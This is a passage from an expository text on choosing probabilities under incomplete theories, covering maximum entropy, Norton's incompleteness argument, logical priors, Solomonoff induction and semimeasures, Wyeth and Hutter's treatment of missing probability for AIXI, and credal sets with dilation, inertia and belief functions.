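The principle of indifference gives every case the same probability when nothing distinguishes one case from another. A theory that already has some prices usually rules this out. If the four kinds of weekend in the rain example each had a probability of 1/4, rain on Saturday would cost 0.5, but the forecaster's price is 0.6. The principle of maximum entropy covers such situations. Among all the measures that agree with the theory, it selects the one with the greatest entropy,

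H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ.

Entropy is the average log loss, in bits, of a forecaster who uses the true measure. It is zero if one case is certain and largest if all cases are equally likely.

As before, rain on both days has probability q₁, and the other three cases have 0.6 − q₁, 0.7 − q₁ and q₁ − 0.3. Setting the derivative of H to zero gives

q₁(q₁ − 0.3) = (0.6 − q₁)(0.7 − q₁).

The squares cancel, which leaves q₁ = 0.42. The entropy there is 1.85 bits, compared with 1.57 at the lower end of the range and 1.30 at the upper end. Since 0.42 is 0.6 × 0.7, the two days are independent under the maximum-entropy distribution.

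A good argument for this choice is that no other completion has as low a worst-case average loss. Under the independent measure, the log loss for the weekend is the loss on Saturday's weather plus the loss on Sunday's, and the theory determines the average of each. The average total is therefore 1.85 bits whichever measure in the incomplete model is true. If the days are independent, every other forecast loses more than 1.85 bits on average, because a forecaster minimises her average loss by using the true measure.

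But this guarantee applies to a particular list of cases. Suppose the forecaster divides "rain on both days" into two cases by whether the night between them is dry. Her theory contains nothing about the night, so maximum entropy gives the two new cases equal shares. The left side of the equation above must now be twice the right side, and the price of rain on both days rises to 0.455. If she instead divides "Saturday only" by whether the rain starts before or after noon, the price falls to 0.387. By dividing the cases more finely, she can bring the price as close as she likes to any number between 0.3 and 0.6 without learning anything about the weather.

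One can prevent this by fixing a reference measure r and choosing the measure q that minimises the relative entropy, Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/rᵢ). If r gives 1/8 to each half of "rain on both days" and 1/4 to each of the other three cases, the price returns to 0.42. The forecaster then has to justify r, which her theory doesn't supply either.

### Norton's incompleteness argument

Norton (2015), in *The Ideal of the Completeness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, argues that this problem has no general solution. He asks whether a calculus could be complete, meaning that its rules alone determine how strongly each proposition supports every other. This differs from the completeness of a hypothesis.

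He first shows how an outside judgement can decide a result. Suppose there are 10 simple hypotheses and 100 complicated ones, and that a simple one and a complicated one fit the evidence equally well. If the two groups have equal total priors, spread evenly within each group, the simple hypothesis ends up ten times as probable as the complicated one. If all 110 hypotheses have equal priors, which the probability calculus also permits, the two are equally probable.

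Norton argues that we cannot learn the right assignment from further evidence by extending the calculation to more and more propositions until nothing is left outside. For any finite set of propositions, the atoms are the strongest consistent propositions that one can build from them. If the calculus uses nothing from outside, the degrees of support can depend only on which propositions entail which. Swapping the labels of two atoms leaves these relations unchanged, so the calculus has to treat all atoms alike. The support that B gives to A can then depend only on four counts: how many atoms make both true, only A true, only B true, and neither true. For probabilities, this amounts to the principle of indifference.

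Norton then imagines that the police are looking for an art thief who is in Boston, New York, Philadelphia or Pittsburgh. They learn that he is in an Atlantic port, which excludes Pittsburgh and leaves each of the other cities with a probability of 1/3. Dividing each city into 10 possible hiding places doesn't change these probabilities. But if the thief's confederate at police headquarters divides Boston into 1,000 hiding places and leaves the others at 10, the probability that the thief is in Boston rises to 1,000/1,020, or 0.98. The confederate could have done the same for New York. However far the police have refined their list, a further refinement can change the probabilities again.

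The police could reject the confederate's list and use one that reflects where a thief might actually hide, but they would then be relying on their knowledge of the cities, which the calculus doesn't contain. The confederate couldn't manipulate a calculus whose results did not depend on the counts, but Norton argues that, given a continuity condition, such a calculus would have to assign the same degree of support everywhere.

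The argument also applies beyond probability. Norton considers a rival measure of support, m(A and B)² / (m(A) × m(B)), where m is the share of atoms in which a proposition is true. Under this measure, with one atom per city, the evidence supports "Boston" to degree 1/3 and "Boston or Pittsburgh" only to degree 1/6, although ordinary conditional probability gives both 1/3. The rival measure still depends only on counts of atoms, so the confederate can manipulate it too.

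A subjective Bayesian, who regards a prior as a personal opinion, can break the symmetry between atoms by choosing unequal priors. Norton objects that her conditional probabilities then mix opinion with evidence and no longer measure support alone. This does not show that her method is irrational, and she may never have claimed to measure support alone. The argument also does not rule out good calculi for particular subjects. Norton thinks that such calculi exist and that facts about each subject justify them. A completion can therefore be reasonable, but only for reasons outside the partial theory.

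### Priors over the completions of a logical theory

Even if a prior must contain something that the theory does not, one can require it to keep every possibility open and to allow learning. Logicians have looked for such priors for theories written as axioms. The possible outcomes are then the theory's completions, which are the consistent ways to decide whether each sentence is true or false.

Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a theory always comes from a probability measure over the theory's completions. *Logical Induction* (2016) gives three sufficient conditions for coherence: every provable sentence has probability 1, every refutable sentence has probability 0, and if the axioms rule out two sentences both being true, the probability of their disjunction is the sum of their probabilities. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) describes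 such an assignment as a "weighted mixture" of all the consistent ways to assign truth values. Choosing a prior for a logical theory therefore means choosing weights for its completions.

There are usually too many completions to list, let alone to give equal weights. Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, instead list the sentences that have a suitable model (a mathematical structure in which the sentence is true). For the i-th sentence they pick one such model and give it the weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, … sum to 1. The probability of any sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true. Every sentence has a consistent truth value in each model, so the prior is coherent. Each listed sentence is true in at least one chosen model, so none of them has probability zero.

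This last property matters because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. Hutter and colleagues illustrate it with ravens numbered 1, 2, 3, …, each either black or not. If one applies indifference to the ravens' colours, every pattern of colours for the first n ravens has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Even after a million black ravens, the next one has probability 1/2 of being black. The probability that all ravens are black starts at zero and stays there. If the prior instead gives 1% weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black and 99% to indifference, then after ten black ravens that hypothesis has probability 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99/1,024), or about 0.91. A serious objection to using indifference on the individual facts is therefore that observing some of them gives no information about the others.

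A positive prior for "all ravens are black" is still not quite enough for certainty in the limit. The prior must also satisfy the Gaifman condition: the probability of a general statement equals the limit of the probabilities that its first n instances are all true. Given n black ravens, the probability that all ravens are black is

P(all are black) / P(the first n are black).

This ratio tends to 1 if the numerator is positive and the denominator tends to it. The denominator may not tend to the numerator, because a model may contain an object that no expression in the language names. If that object is a white raven, every raven one can name may be black even though the general statement is false. Under a prior that gives weight to such a model, the probability of the general statement stays bounded below 1, however many black ravens one observes.

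Hutter and colleagues therefore use only models in which any two different functions differ on some nameable object. Some consistent sentences are true only in the excluded models, so the prior gives them probability zero. In some languages, no prior that satisfies the Gaifman condition can give every consistent sentence a positive probability.

The Gaifman condition is very strong in arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If it is true, a finite calculation proves each instance, so each instance has probability 1, and by the Gaifman condition so does the conjecture. If it is false, a counterexample refutes it and its probability is 0. A prior that satisfies the condition therefore assigns probability 1 to every true conjecture of this kind and 0 to every false one, so it cannot represent a mathematician's uncertainty about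 them.

Abram Demski proposed a prior with a more explicit construction in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012). As Jeremy Hahn describes it in notes on logical priors, the procedure draws sentences at random, with probability proportional to 2⁻ˡᵉⁿᵍᵗʰ. It keeps each sentence unless the sentence contradicts, or already follows from, those kept so far. Repeating this forever produces a completion of the theory, and a sentence's prior probability is the probability that this random completion contains it. Any sentence consistent with the axioms has positive probability, because it might be drawn first.

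This prior depends on the language. Suppose the only sentences that could be drawn were "X", which is three symbols long, and "not X", which is four. The first draw would settle the question, and it would be "X" with probability 2/3. If the language instead had a basic symbol for the opposite of X, so that X was the longer sentence, the probability of X would be 1/3. A real language has many other sentences that bear on X, which may weaken the effect, but rewriting the language can still change the prices, just as dividing the cases does under maximum entropy.

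One can also choose the completion with the best worst-case score. *Maximize Worst Case Bayes Score* does this, supposing that an adversary sees the probabilities and then selects the model on which they score worst. This resembles the log-loss defence of maximum entropy. The post describes the resulting prior as interesting but not as good as Demski's.

### Why no such prior is computable for arithmetic

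Calculating coherent prices for propositional logic is always possible, though it may be very slow. For arithmetic it is impossible. Assume that Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and let P be a coherent prior that gives every theorem probability 1. Then no program, given any sentence φ and any desired accuracy, can always calculate P(φ) to that accuracy.

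We can use this program to build a sorter that answers "yes" or "no" to every sentence. Given φ, the sorter calculates P(φ) with an error of at most 1/4, then answers "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. If φ is provable, P(φ) is 1, so the calculated value is at least 3/4 and the answer is "yes". If φ is refutable, P(φ) is 0, so the calculated value is at most 1/4 and the answer is "no". If φ is neither, the sorter may give either answer.

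Now use Gödel's method for writing sentences about themselves. It yields a sentence G for which Peano arithmetic proves that

G is true if and only if the sorter answers "no" to G.

Suppose the sorter answers "no" to G. Its run is a finite calculation, and Peano arithmetic can prove the result of any finite calculation. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the sorter answers "no" to G, and so it proves G. But the sorter answers "yes" to every provable sentence, so it must answer "yes" to G, which contradicts the assumption.

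Suppose instead that the sorter answers "yes" to G. Peano arithmetic then proves that the answer is "yes", and therefore not "no", and so refutes G. But the sorter answers "no" to every refutable sentence, so this case is also contradictory. The sorter therefore cannot exist, and no program can calculate P.

Relaxing the demand for certainty does not help much. An assignment that gave provable sentences probabilities above 2/3 and refutable sentences probabilities below 1/3 would also be impossible to compute, because it too could be used to sort provable sentences from refutable ones. The obstacle is the requirement to respect all logical consequences at once, including those whose proofs nobody has found.

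A program can still produce prices that converge to those of a coherent prior. For Demski's prior, the program searches for contradictions for a limited time, keeps the sentences that have passed so far, and discards any that a longer search shows to be inconsistent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes the prior as coherent and computably approximable for this reason. But no general method can determine how far the approximate prices are from their limits, since such a method would make the prior computable. Logical induction, a market method for pricing sentences, also has coherent prices only in the limit.

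### Solomonoff induction and missing probability

For sequences of observations, the best-known single prior is the one Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It is a mixture in which every program is a hypothesis and shorter programs have more weight. It can be defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program. The computer reads its program from a series of fair coin tosses and writes its output one bit at a time, with no way to erase. The prior probability of a string x, written M(x), is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2⁻ˡ, so each additional bit halves its weight.

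The main theorem about M is that if a computable measure generates the data, M's predictions converge, with probability 1, to the true conditional probabilities. This holds because M(x) is never smaller than some fixed fraction of the probability that this measure gives to x. Using a different universal computer changes M by at most a constant factor, which cannot affect this convergence. For any finite amount of data, however, the choice of computer can determine which prediction gets the higher probability. Relatedly, Norton regards the preference for short programs as a contingent claim about the world that itself needs evidence.

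*Logical Prior Probability* explains why M fails as a prior for logic when the axioms are written as a string of bits and M is used to predict which sentences come next. The predictions take no account of logical consequence, so they leave some probability for the negations of the axioms themselves. A later modification of Demski's procedure, which *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes, instead draws random programs that print lists of sentences and keeps each list that is consistent with those already kept. A single draw can then add infinitely many sentences. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that this still doesn't give the prior Solomonoff induction's advantages for empirical questions. The argument is a proof sketch with an acknowledged gap, so the question seems to be open.

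M itself is not quite a probability measure. A string must continue with either 0 or 1, so a measure ν satisfies ν(x) = ν(x0) + ν(x1). A semimeasure only satisfies

ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1).

The difference between the two sides is the missing probability at x. For M, it comes from programs that print x and then print nothing more, either because they halt or because they run forever without further output.

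A toy mixture of three programs shows how probability can go missing. The first, with weight 1/2, prints 1s without end. The second, with weight 1/4, prints 0s without end. The third, also with weight 1/4, prints a single 1 and then stops printing. The string "1" has probability 3/4, "11" has 1/2 and "10" has 0, so 1/4 is missing after "1". After a 1, the conditional probability of another 1 is (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3, and that of a 0 is zero. The remaining 1/3 goes to neither symbol because the third program prints nothing after its first 1.

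It would be simplest to leave the silent program out of the mixture. With three programs one can do so, but no algorithm can identify all the programs that eventually fall silent, because it would solve the halting problem. Solomonoff's own remedy was normalisation, which divides the available probability between the two possible bits at each step:

M_norm(next bit is b, given x) = M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

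In the toy mixture, the normalised probability of a second 1 is 1. Normalisation makes M a measure, and therefore a full completion. For a long time normalising seemed a matter of taste, because the usual theorems hold with or without it.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

The difference matters for partial rules, such as the one in Hutter's open problem about copied bits. The main theorem about M does not apply to that problem, because the sequence need not come from a computable measure.

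Lattimore and colleagues answered the question for any computable rule that, after each stretch of data, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If the rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and all of them are correct, then the probability that the normalised mixture gives to the rule's predictions converges to 1. This holds whatever the other bits are.

Their proof looks at the programs that reproduce the data so far and then print the wrong bit. Because the rule is computable, one can check each program's output against it and cut the output off at the first violation, which turns the program into one that prints a single finite string and stops. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved that, along any infinite sequence, the programs that print exactly the data so far and stop have a vanishing share of the weight of all programs whose output begins with those data.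 Changing the last bit of a string changes the weight of the programs that stop there by at most a constant factor, so the weight of the wrong bit becomes negligible compared with that of the right one.

Without normalisation, M can fail on the copying rule itself. The first step in showing this is to construct a string after which almost all of M's probability is missing. We choose a number n, start with the empty string, and run all programs in parallel, so that the estimates of M rise towards their true values. Whenever the estimate for one continuation of the string exceeds 2⁻ⁿ, we extend the string with the other bit. Each extension discards more than 2⁻ⁿ of probability, so there can be fewer than 2ⁿ extensions. When the process stops, each continuation has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. But n is enough to describe the whole string, so M gives the string a probability of at least about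 1/n². For n = 30, ignoring constant factors, the string has a probability of about 1 in 900, and its two continuations together have a probability of at most 2 in a billion.

Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such strings together and then write every bit twice. The copying rule always holds in the resulting sequence, but M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1, because M keeps assigning a substantial share of the probability to neither bit. Its probability for the wrong bit still tends to zero, and its probability for the right bit stays above some positive constant. Anyone who predicts the likelier bit would therefore eventually be right every time, but M would be less useful to a trader who needed an accurate price.

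The positive result covers only rules that are always right, so it does not cover Theory A, on which the second bit copies the first with probability 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues left such probabilistic rules as an open question. They proved nothing about how quickly the mixture learns, and they suspected that the result fails for rules that may run for ever instead of declining to predict. The theorem shows that a single prior can learn exact partial rules, but nobody could calculate its forecasts, because the normalised mixture is uncomputable.

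### Missing probability as an ending or as ignorance

Normalisation removes the missing probability but leaves open what it represents. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare two interpretations of the missing probability for AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts with an interactive version of Solomonoff's mixture and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Calculating that expected reward requires assigning a value to the missing part.

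On the first interpretation, the sequence may end. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure with total probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure over finite and infinite sequences. Under that measure, the missing probability at x is the probability that the sequence stops after x. Researchers have called this a chance of death when the sequence is an agent's history. The agent then needs to assign values to histories that stop as well as those that continue.

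On the second interpretation, the sequence continues, but the hypothesis leaves open how. The semimeasure then represents its core, the set of all probability measures p with p(A) ≥ ν(A) for every event A. Informally, each measure in the core distributes the missing probability at x in its own way among the infinite sequences that begin with x. The core is convex, so on this interpretation a semimeasure is an incomplete model.

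To get a single expected value from it, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which for a payoff f that is never negative is

∫₀^∞ ν(f ≥ b) db.

For each level b, we take the semimeasure ν of the event that the payoff is at least b, then add these values over all levels. If ν is a measure, the result is the ordinary expected value.

Take the toy mixture again, and suppose a bet pays 10 if the sequence begins with 11, 4 if it begins with 0, and 2 if it begins with 10. Every sequence pays at least 2, so ν(f ≥ b) is 1 for levels up to 2. Between 2 and 4, the event consists of the sequences that begin with 11 or with 0, which have 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The missing quarter does not count towards this event, because the silent program's output might have continued with 10. Between 4 and 10, only the sequences that begin with 11 remain, with 1/2. The integral is therefore

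2 × 1 + 2 × 3/4 + 6 × 1/2 = 6.5.

Giving the missing quarter to the worst continuation yields the same number: 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 6.5. The results agree because, for bounded payoffs and semimeasures of this kind, the Choquet integral is the smallest expected value that any measure in the core gives. The bet's value depends heavily on what one does with the missing quarter.

| Treatment of the missing quarter | Value of the bet |
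|---|---|
| It goes to the worst continuation, 10 (Choquet integral) | 6.5 |
| It goes to the best continuation, 11 | 8.5 |
| Normalisation | 8.5 |
| The sequence ends, and this is worth 0 | 6 |
| The sequence ends, and this is worth −100 | −19 |

Normalisation happens to agree with the best case here, because no program in the mixture prints 10. The last two values lie outside the range the core allows, since every infinite sequence yields at least 2. This illustrates Wyeth and Hutter's result that the interpretation on which sequences end permits expected values that no Choquet integral can reproduce.

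In the standard setting, however, an agent that treats the missing probability as death chooses the same actions as one that treats it as ignorance and prepares for the worst. If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, the worst continuation of any history is an endless run of zeros, which is worth the same as stopping. The usual value function for AIXI therefore equals the Choquet integral of the total reward.

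Interpreting missing probability as death or as ignorance can lead to different choices when 0 is not a possible reward. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between a safe action with reward 1 and a risky action with reward 2, which has a 1/2 chance of ending the sequence before the reward arrives. The first reward has weight 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, with no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the safe action is better. If it means ignorance, and 1 and 2 are the only possible rewards, a pessimistic agent's worst case is a reward of 1 at every remaining step, rather than death. Always taking the risk is then worth 1 + (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

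Wyeth and Hutter also found a computational advantage for the Choquet integral. If the utility function is continuous and nonnegative, and a program can approximate both it and the semimeasure from below, a program can also approximate the Choquet value from below. Under the death interpretation, this can fail if rewards can be negative. The practical gain is small because known methods for approximating AIXI need only a weaker kind of approximation.

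Neither interpretation is clearly right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match an agent's actual chance of death. They also acknowledge that not knowing how a sequence continues is no reason in itself to expect the worst. They suggest that one might instead look for a principled normalisation, which would again replace the whole set with a single measure.

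## Keeping a range and learning from evidence

A forecaster whose theory allows any price from 0.3 to 0.6 for rain on both days can also keep the whole range as her opinion instead of choosing one price. Her belief state is then a credal set, a closed convex set of probability measures ("closed" means that it contains the limits of its members). Any theory of learning has to explain how this set should change with new evidence, which is harder than it seems.

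### The case for a range

Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads about half the time in a hundred tosses, and another knows nothing about a coin's bias. Both may assign heads a probability of 0.5. James Joyce, a philosopher who defends credal sets, argues that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. With a credal set, the first person can assign heads exactly 0.5 and the second can assign it a range from 0 to 1.

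A Bayesian can answer that the difference shows up in how the two people learn. One more head barely moves the first person's price, while under Laplace's rule it moves the second person's from 1/2 to 2/3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that it doesn't justify preferring to bet on the familiar coin. Many people do have such preferences. Given the urn with 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion, they would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single measure fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. Both choices do fit lower prices of 1/3 for red, 0 for blue, 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". But they are weak evidence for credal sets, since people may suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

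A range also lets a forecaster decline both sides of a bet. If she has a single price and accepts every bet she doesn't expect to lose money on, she must take at least one side of any bet. With separate lower and upper prices, she can refuse both sides at any price in between.

Indifference can't represent this kind of suspended judgement, because its prices depend on how one describes the possibilities. For a quantity between 1 and 2, a uniform distribution gives values below 1.5 a probability of 1/2, but a uniform distribution over its reciprocal gives them 2/3. The time that ice spends in a cloud and the rate at which it falls are related in this way. The set of all probability measures is the same whichever quantity one uses.

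### Conditioning every measure in the set

The usual rule for learning is to apply ordinary conditioning to each member. If P is the credal set and E the evidence, the new set is

P(· | E) = { p(· | E) : p is in P and p(E) > 0 }.

The set is like a committee whose members have different priors. When evidence arrives, members who gave it probability zero leave, and the rest update by Bayes' rule.

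The rain forecaster priced rain at 0.6 for Saturday and 0.7 for Sunday. If Saturday is wet, her probability of rain on Sunday ranges from 0.5 to 1, as before. If Saturday is dry, the probability is (0.7 − q₁)/0.4, where q₁ is the probability of rain on both days, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1. Her exact price for Sunday therefore becomes a range whatever Saturday's weather is.

### Dilation

This widening is called dilation. Roger White's coin puzzle (2010) makes it look much worse. Suppose you know nothing about a statement S, so its range is 0 to 1. Someone who knows whether S is true takes a fair coin and writes "S" on one side and "not S" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. He hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and it lands with "S" facing up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if S is true.

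Under a measure that gives S probability x, "S" lands face up if S is true and the coin landed heads, with probability x/2, or if S is false and the coin landed tails, with probability (1 − x)/2. The total is 1/2, so the conditional probability of heads given that "S" is face up is x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, the price of heads spreads from exactly 0.5 to the whole interval. If "not S" had landed face up, the conditional probability would have been 1 − x, which covers the same interval.

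White's first objection is that an inscription about an unknown matter seems irrelevant to how the coin fell. His second relies on the Reflection Principle, under which your present opinion should match the one you expect to hold later. You know that your range for heads will soon be 0 to 1 whatever you see, so the principle requires it to be 0 to 1 already, even though the coin is fair.

Joyce and others reply that the inscription is irrelevant only if x is exactly 1/2. A committee member who gives S a probability of 0.9 will move her probability for heads to 0.9 or 0.1, each with probability 1/2, so her expected future opinion is still 0.5. Every member therefore satisfies the principle. The two possible final states differ as sets, although they give heads the same range. After "S", every member gives heads the same probability as S, and after "not S", every member gives it the same probability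 as "not S". Topey objects in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account, combined with Reflection, can lead to inconsistent beliefs, so its supporters must either find a compelling reason to reject Reflection or accept a precise price in White's case.

The reply explains where the wide range comes from, but a practical problem remains. Suppose you can buy a share in heads for 0.4. Before you look at the coin, every measure in your set gives the purchase an expected gain of 0.1. After you look, your lower price is 0, so you will refuse to buy if your rule is to pay no more than your lower price. You can foresee this, so you have a reason not to look. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single measure never has such a reason when looking is free. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that a later attempt to save his result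 for credal sets succeeded only in part.

### Inertia

Evidence can also leave a credal set's range of probabilities unchanged. Suppose exactly one of two hypotheses is true, and the evidence is 1,000 times more probable under the first. Updating multiplies each measure's odds on the first hypothesis by 1,000. If the prior probabilities of that hypothesis run from 0 to 1, its odds run from zero to infinity, and they still do after being multiplied by 1,000. Only evidence that refutes one of the hypotheses outright can narrow the range.

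Peter Walley did not consider this a defect. He called the completely open sets "rather trivial models" and thought a trivial model appropriate for complete ignorance. A nearly open set responds much better to evidence. If the prior probabilities run from 0.01 to 0.99, the same evidence raises the lower end to 0.91 and the upper end to 0.99999.

Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model uses this idea for repeated trials. In the case of two outcomes, each measure in the model starts with some probability t that the next trial is a success. After k successes in n trials, its probability for the next success is

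(k + st) / (n + s).

The number s is the same for every measure, while t takes every value between 0 and 1. Using a measure amounts to adding s imaginary trials, a fraction t of them successes, to the data. Laplace's rule is the measure with s = 2 and t = 1/2. Before any data, the range of probabilities covers everything between 0 and 1. With s = 2 and 8 successes in 10 trials, it runs from 8/12 to 10/12, or 0.67 to 0.83. After 80 successes in 100 trials, it runs from 0.78 to 0.80.

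The model learns because every member of the set responds to the data at the same rate, which is set by s and has to be assumed. With s = 10, the same 8 successes in 10 trials give a range from 0.40 to 0.90. If s could be any positive number, inertia would return, because however much data there was, the set would contain measures that the data barely changed. This is awkward for the view that the evidence alone can fix the credal set, with every prior that the evidence permits included, and Castro and Hart have used inertia to argue against that view.

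Another remedy changes the updating rule instead of the prior. After the evidence comes in, the forecaster drops every measure that gave it a very small probability, though she has to choose the cut-off. Suppose the first hypothesis gives the evidence probability 1, the second gives it 0.001, and she drops all measures that gave it less than a tenth of the highest probability that any measure gave it. The range for the first hypothesis, which had been 0 to 1, then runs from 0.991 to 1.

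### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against ranges concerns action. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) claims that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, you know that someone will offer you two bets in turn on a coin of unknown bias. Bet A loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails. Bet B wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, so refusing both seems irrational.

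If heads has probability h, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25h and bet B has 25h − 10. A's expected value is negative only if h is above 0.6, and B's only if h is below 0.4, so someone with a single price always wants at least one of the bets. For someone whose range for h is 0 to 1, each bet has an expected value anywhere from −10 to 15. Refusing A seems permissible, and so does refusing B when it is offered. Elga argued that no decision rule for credal sets could require accepting at least one of the bets.

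That claim was too strong, as Elga acknowledged in an erratum. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend the rule of maximising the lowest expected value in the set, and Chandler's 2014 reply, *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's conclusion. The rule works here if the agent looks ahead. Once she holds A, adding B guarantees her 5, while stopping leaves her with a worst case of −10, so she knows she would take B. Accepting A is therefore worth 5 to her. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and end with 0, so she accepts both bets. An agent who looked at each bet in isolation would refuse both. The rule's success therefore depends on planning, which raises its own difficulties when later preferences diverge from plans.

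Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga assumes too much about sequences of choices, and that a decision rule may permit refusing both bets without being irrational. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, avoids Elga's conclusion by treating an imprecise opinion as vague, in the way that "tall" is vague, rather than as a definite set. Even if Elga's argument worked, it would show only that opinions with a range are hard to act on, not that the evidence supports an exact number.

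### Putting weight on sets of possibilities

Conditioning updates the measures inside a model but never tests the model itself, a limitation that neither White's nor Elga's objection addresses. On theory A, for example, the second bit of each pair copies the first with probability 0.9. Even if half of the copies fail in a long record, every measure that remains in the set still gives the next copy a 0.9 probability of succeeding. To compare theory A with a rival, one has to attach a weight or a score to the whole set.

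Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed belief functions, which attach weights to sets of outcomes. Suppose an informant tells the police that Norton's art thief is in Boston or New York. The informant knows this with probability 0.8, and otherwise his remark is uninformative. The police put a weight of 0.8 on the set {Boston, New York} and 0.2 on the set of all four cities. The lower probability of an event, which Shafer calls its belief, is the total weight of the sets that lie inside it. The upper probability is the total weight of the sets that overlap it. "Boston or New York" has a range from 0.8 to 1, "Pittsburgh" from 0 to 0.2, and "Boston" from 0 to 1. The confederate who divides Boston into 1,000 hiding places can't change these numbers, because the police don't have to divide the 0.8 among the cities.

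Every belief function corresponds to a credal set, which contains all the measures one gets by dividing each weight among the members of its set, but some credal sets correspond to no belief function. The rain forecaster's credal set is an example, because she has exact prices for rain on Saturday and for rain on Sunday but doesn't know how the two days are related. To match her exact prices, each weighted set would have to lie wholly inside "wet Saturday" or wholly outside it, and the same for Sunday. Each set would then contain only one of the four kinds of weekend, so the weights would fix the price of rain on both days, which she leaves open.

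Dempster's rule updates the weights by removing from each set the outcomes that the evidence rules out, dropping any set left empty, and rescaling the rest. It can give a different result from the rule that conditions every measure. Suppose a governor has chosen one of three prisoners, A, B and C, by lot to pardon. A asks the guard to name one of the other two who will not go free, and the guard names B. If the pardon goes to C, the guard had to name B. If it goes to A, the guard could have named B or C, and we know nothing about how he would choose.

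Let q be the probability that the guard names B when A is to be pardoned. Conditioning every measure on hearing B named gives A a probability of q/(1 + q), so A's chance, which was exactly 1/3, now ranges from 0 to 1/2. Dempster's rule starts with a weight of 1/3 on each prisoner's pardon, removes B's weight, and rescales A's and C's to 1/2 each. By symmetry, A's chance would also have risen to 1/2 if the guard had named C. Someone who follows this rule would therefore sell a bet that pays 1 if A is pardoned for 1/3 beforehand and buy it back for 1/2 afterwards, losing 1/6 whichever name the guard gives. Conditioning every measure avoids this certain loss, but its price for the bet dilates from 1/3 to the range from 0 to 1/2 whichever name the guard gives.

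Researchers have not agreed on how to resolve this trade-off. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces*, write that no single operation should be called "the" update of an imprecise model. The rival rules apply to different classes of credal sets, and each preserves coherence only under its own conditions.

### Conjectures that may be silent

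*A Unified Model of Induction* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2009) uses weights on sets to describe how reasoning by partial rules can displace Bayesian reasoning. It represents a hypothesis by the set of all complete histories of the world that are compatible with it. "It always rains when the sky is cloudy" is a very large set because it leaves the weather on clear days open. The agent ignores this hypothesis on a clear day but adds its full weight to the prediction of rain on a cloudy day. A single dry cloudy day rules the hypothesis out permanently.

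A Bayesian is an agent who puts weight only on sets that contain one complete history each. For such an agent, removing the histories that the data contradict is the same as Bayesian updating. When sets can contain several histories, removing the contradicted ones is equivalent to updating a belief function by Dempster's rule.

This suits an exact version of the copying rule, in which the second bit of each pair always equals the first. Suppose the rule has a weight of 0.01 and the other 0.99 is spread evenly over all individual sequences of bits. After four pairs that follow the rule and the first bit of a fifth, the sequences that match these nine bits have a total weight of 0.99/512, or about 0.0019, half of it on each possible next bit. The copying rule still has a weight of 0.01, because it makes no predictions about the first bits and so they don't reduce its weight. The total support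 is 0.011 for a copy and 0.001 for a failure.

In *Dynamics of Inductive Inference in a Unified Framework* (2011), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove a general result of this kind. In their example, an agent predicts each year whether the price of oil will rise, using both Bayesian and case-based conjectures. Each case-based conjecture links just two years, and holds that if each year had certain conditions, the price moved the same way in both. The result assumes that she gives both kinds of conjecture some weight and that her Bayesian prior expresses ignorance of the process. Specifically, the ratio of the prior weights of any two histories of length t is at most a fixed polynomial in t. Similar polynomial limits apply to the weights of the case-based conjectures. Under these assumptions, whatever happens, the weight of the surviving Bayesian conjectures becomes negligible compared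 with that of the case-based conjectures that bear on the next prediction.

The reason is that the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of years, so an ignorant prior can give each one only an exponentially small share. The number of pairs of years grows much more slowly. For example, suppose there are 100 years with two possible outcomes each and no other data, and the agent spreads 0.999 evenly over all histories and 0.001 evenly over the 4,950 pairs. After 50 years, the surviving histories have a total weight of 0.999/2⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, while the 50 pairs that link a past year to the coming year have a total weight of about 10⁻⁵. The pairs overtake the histories after 19 years.

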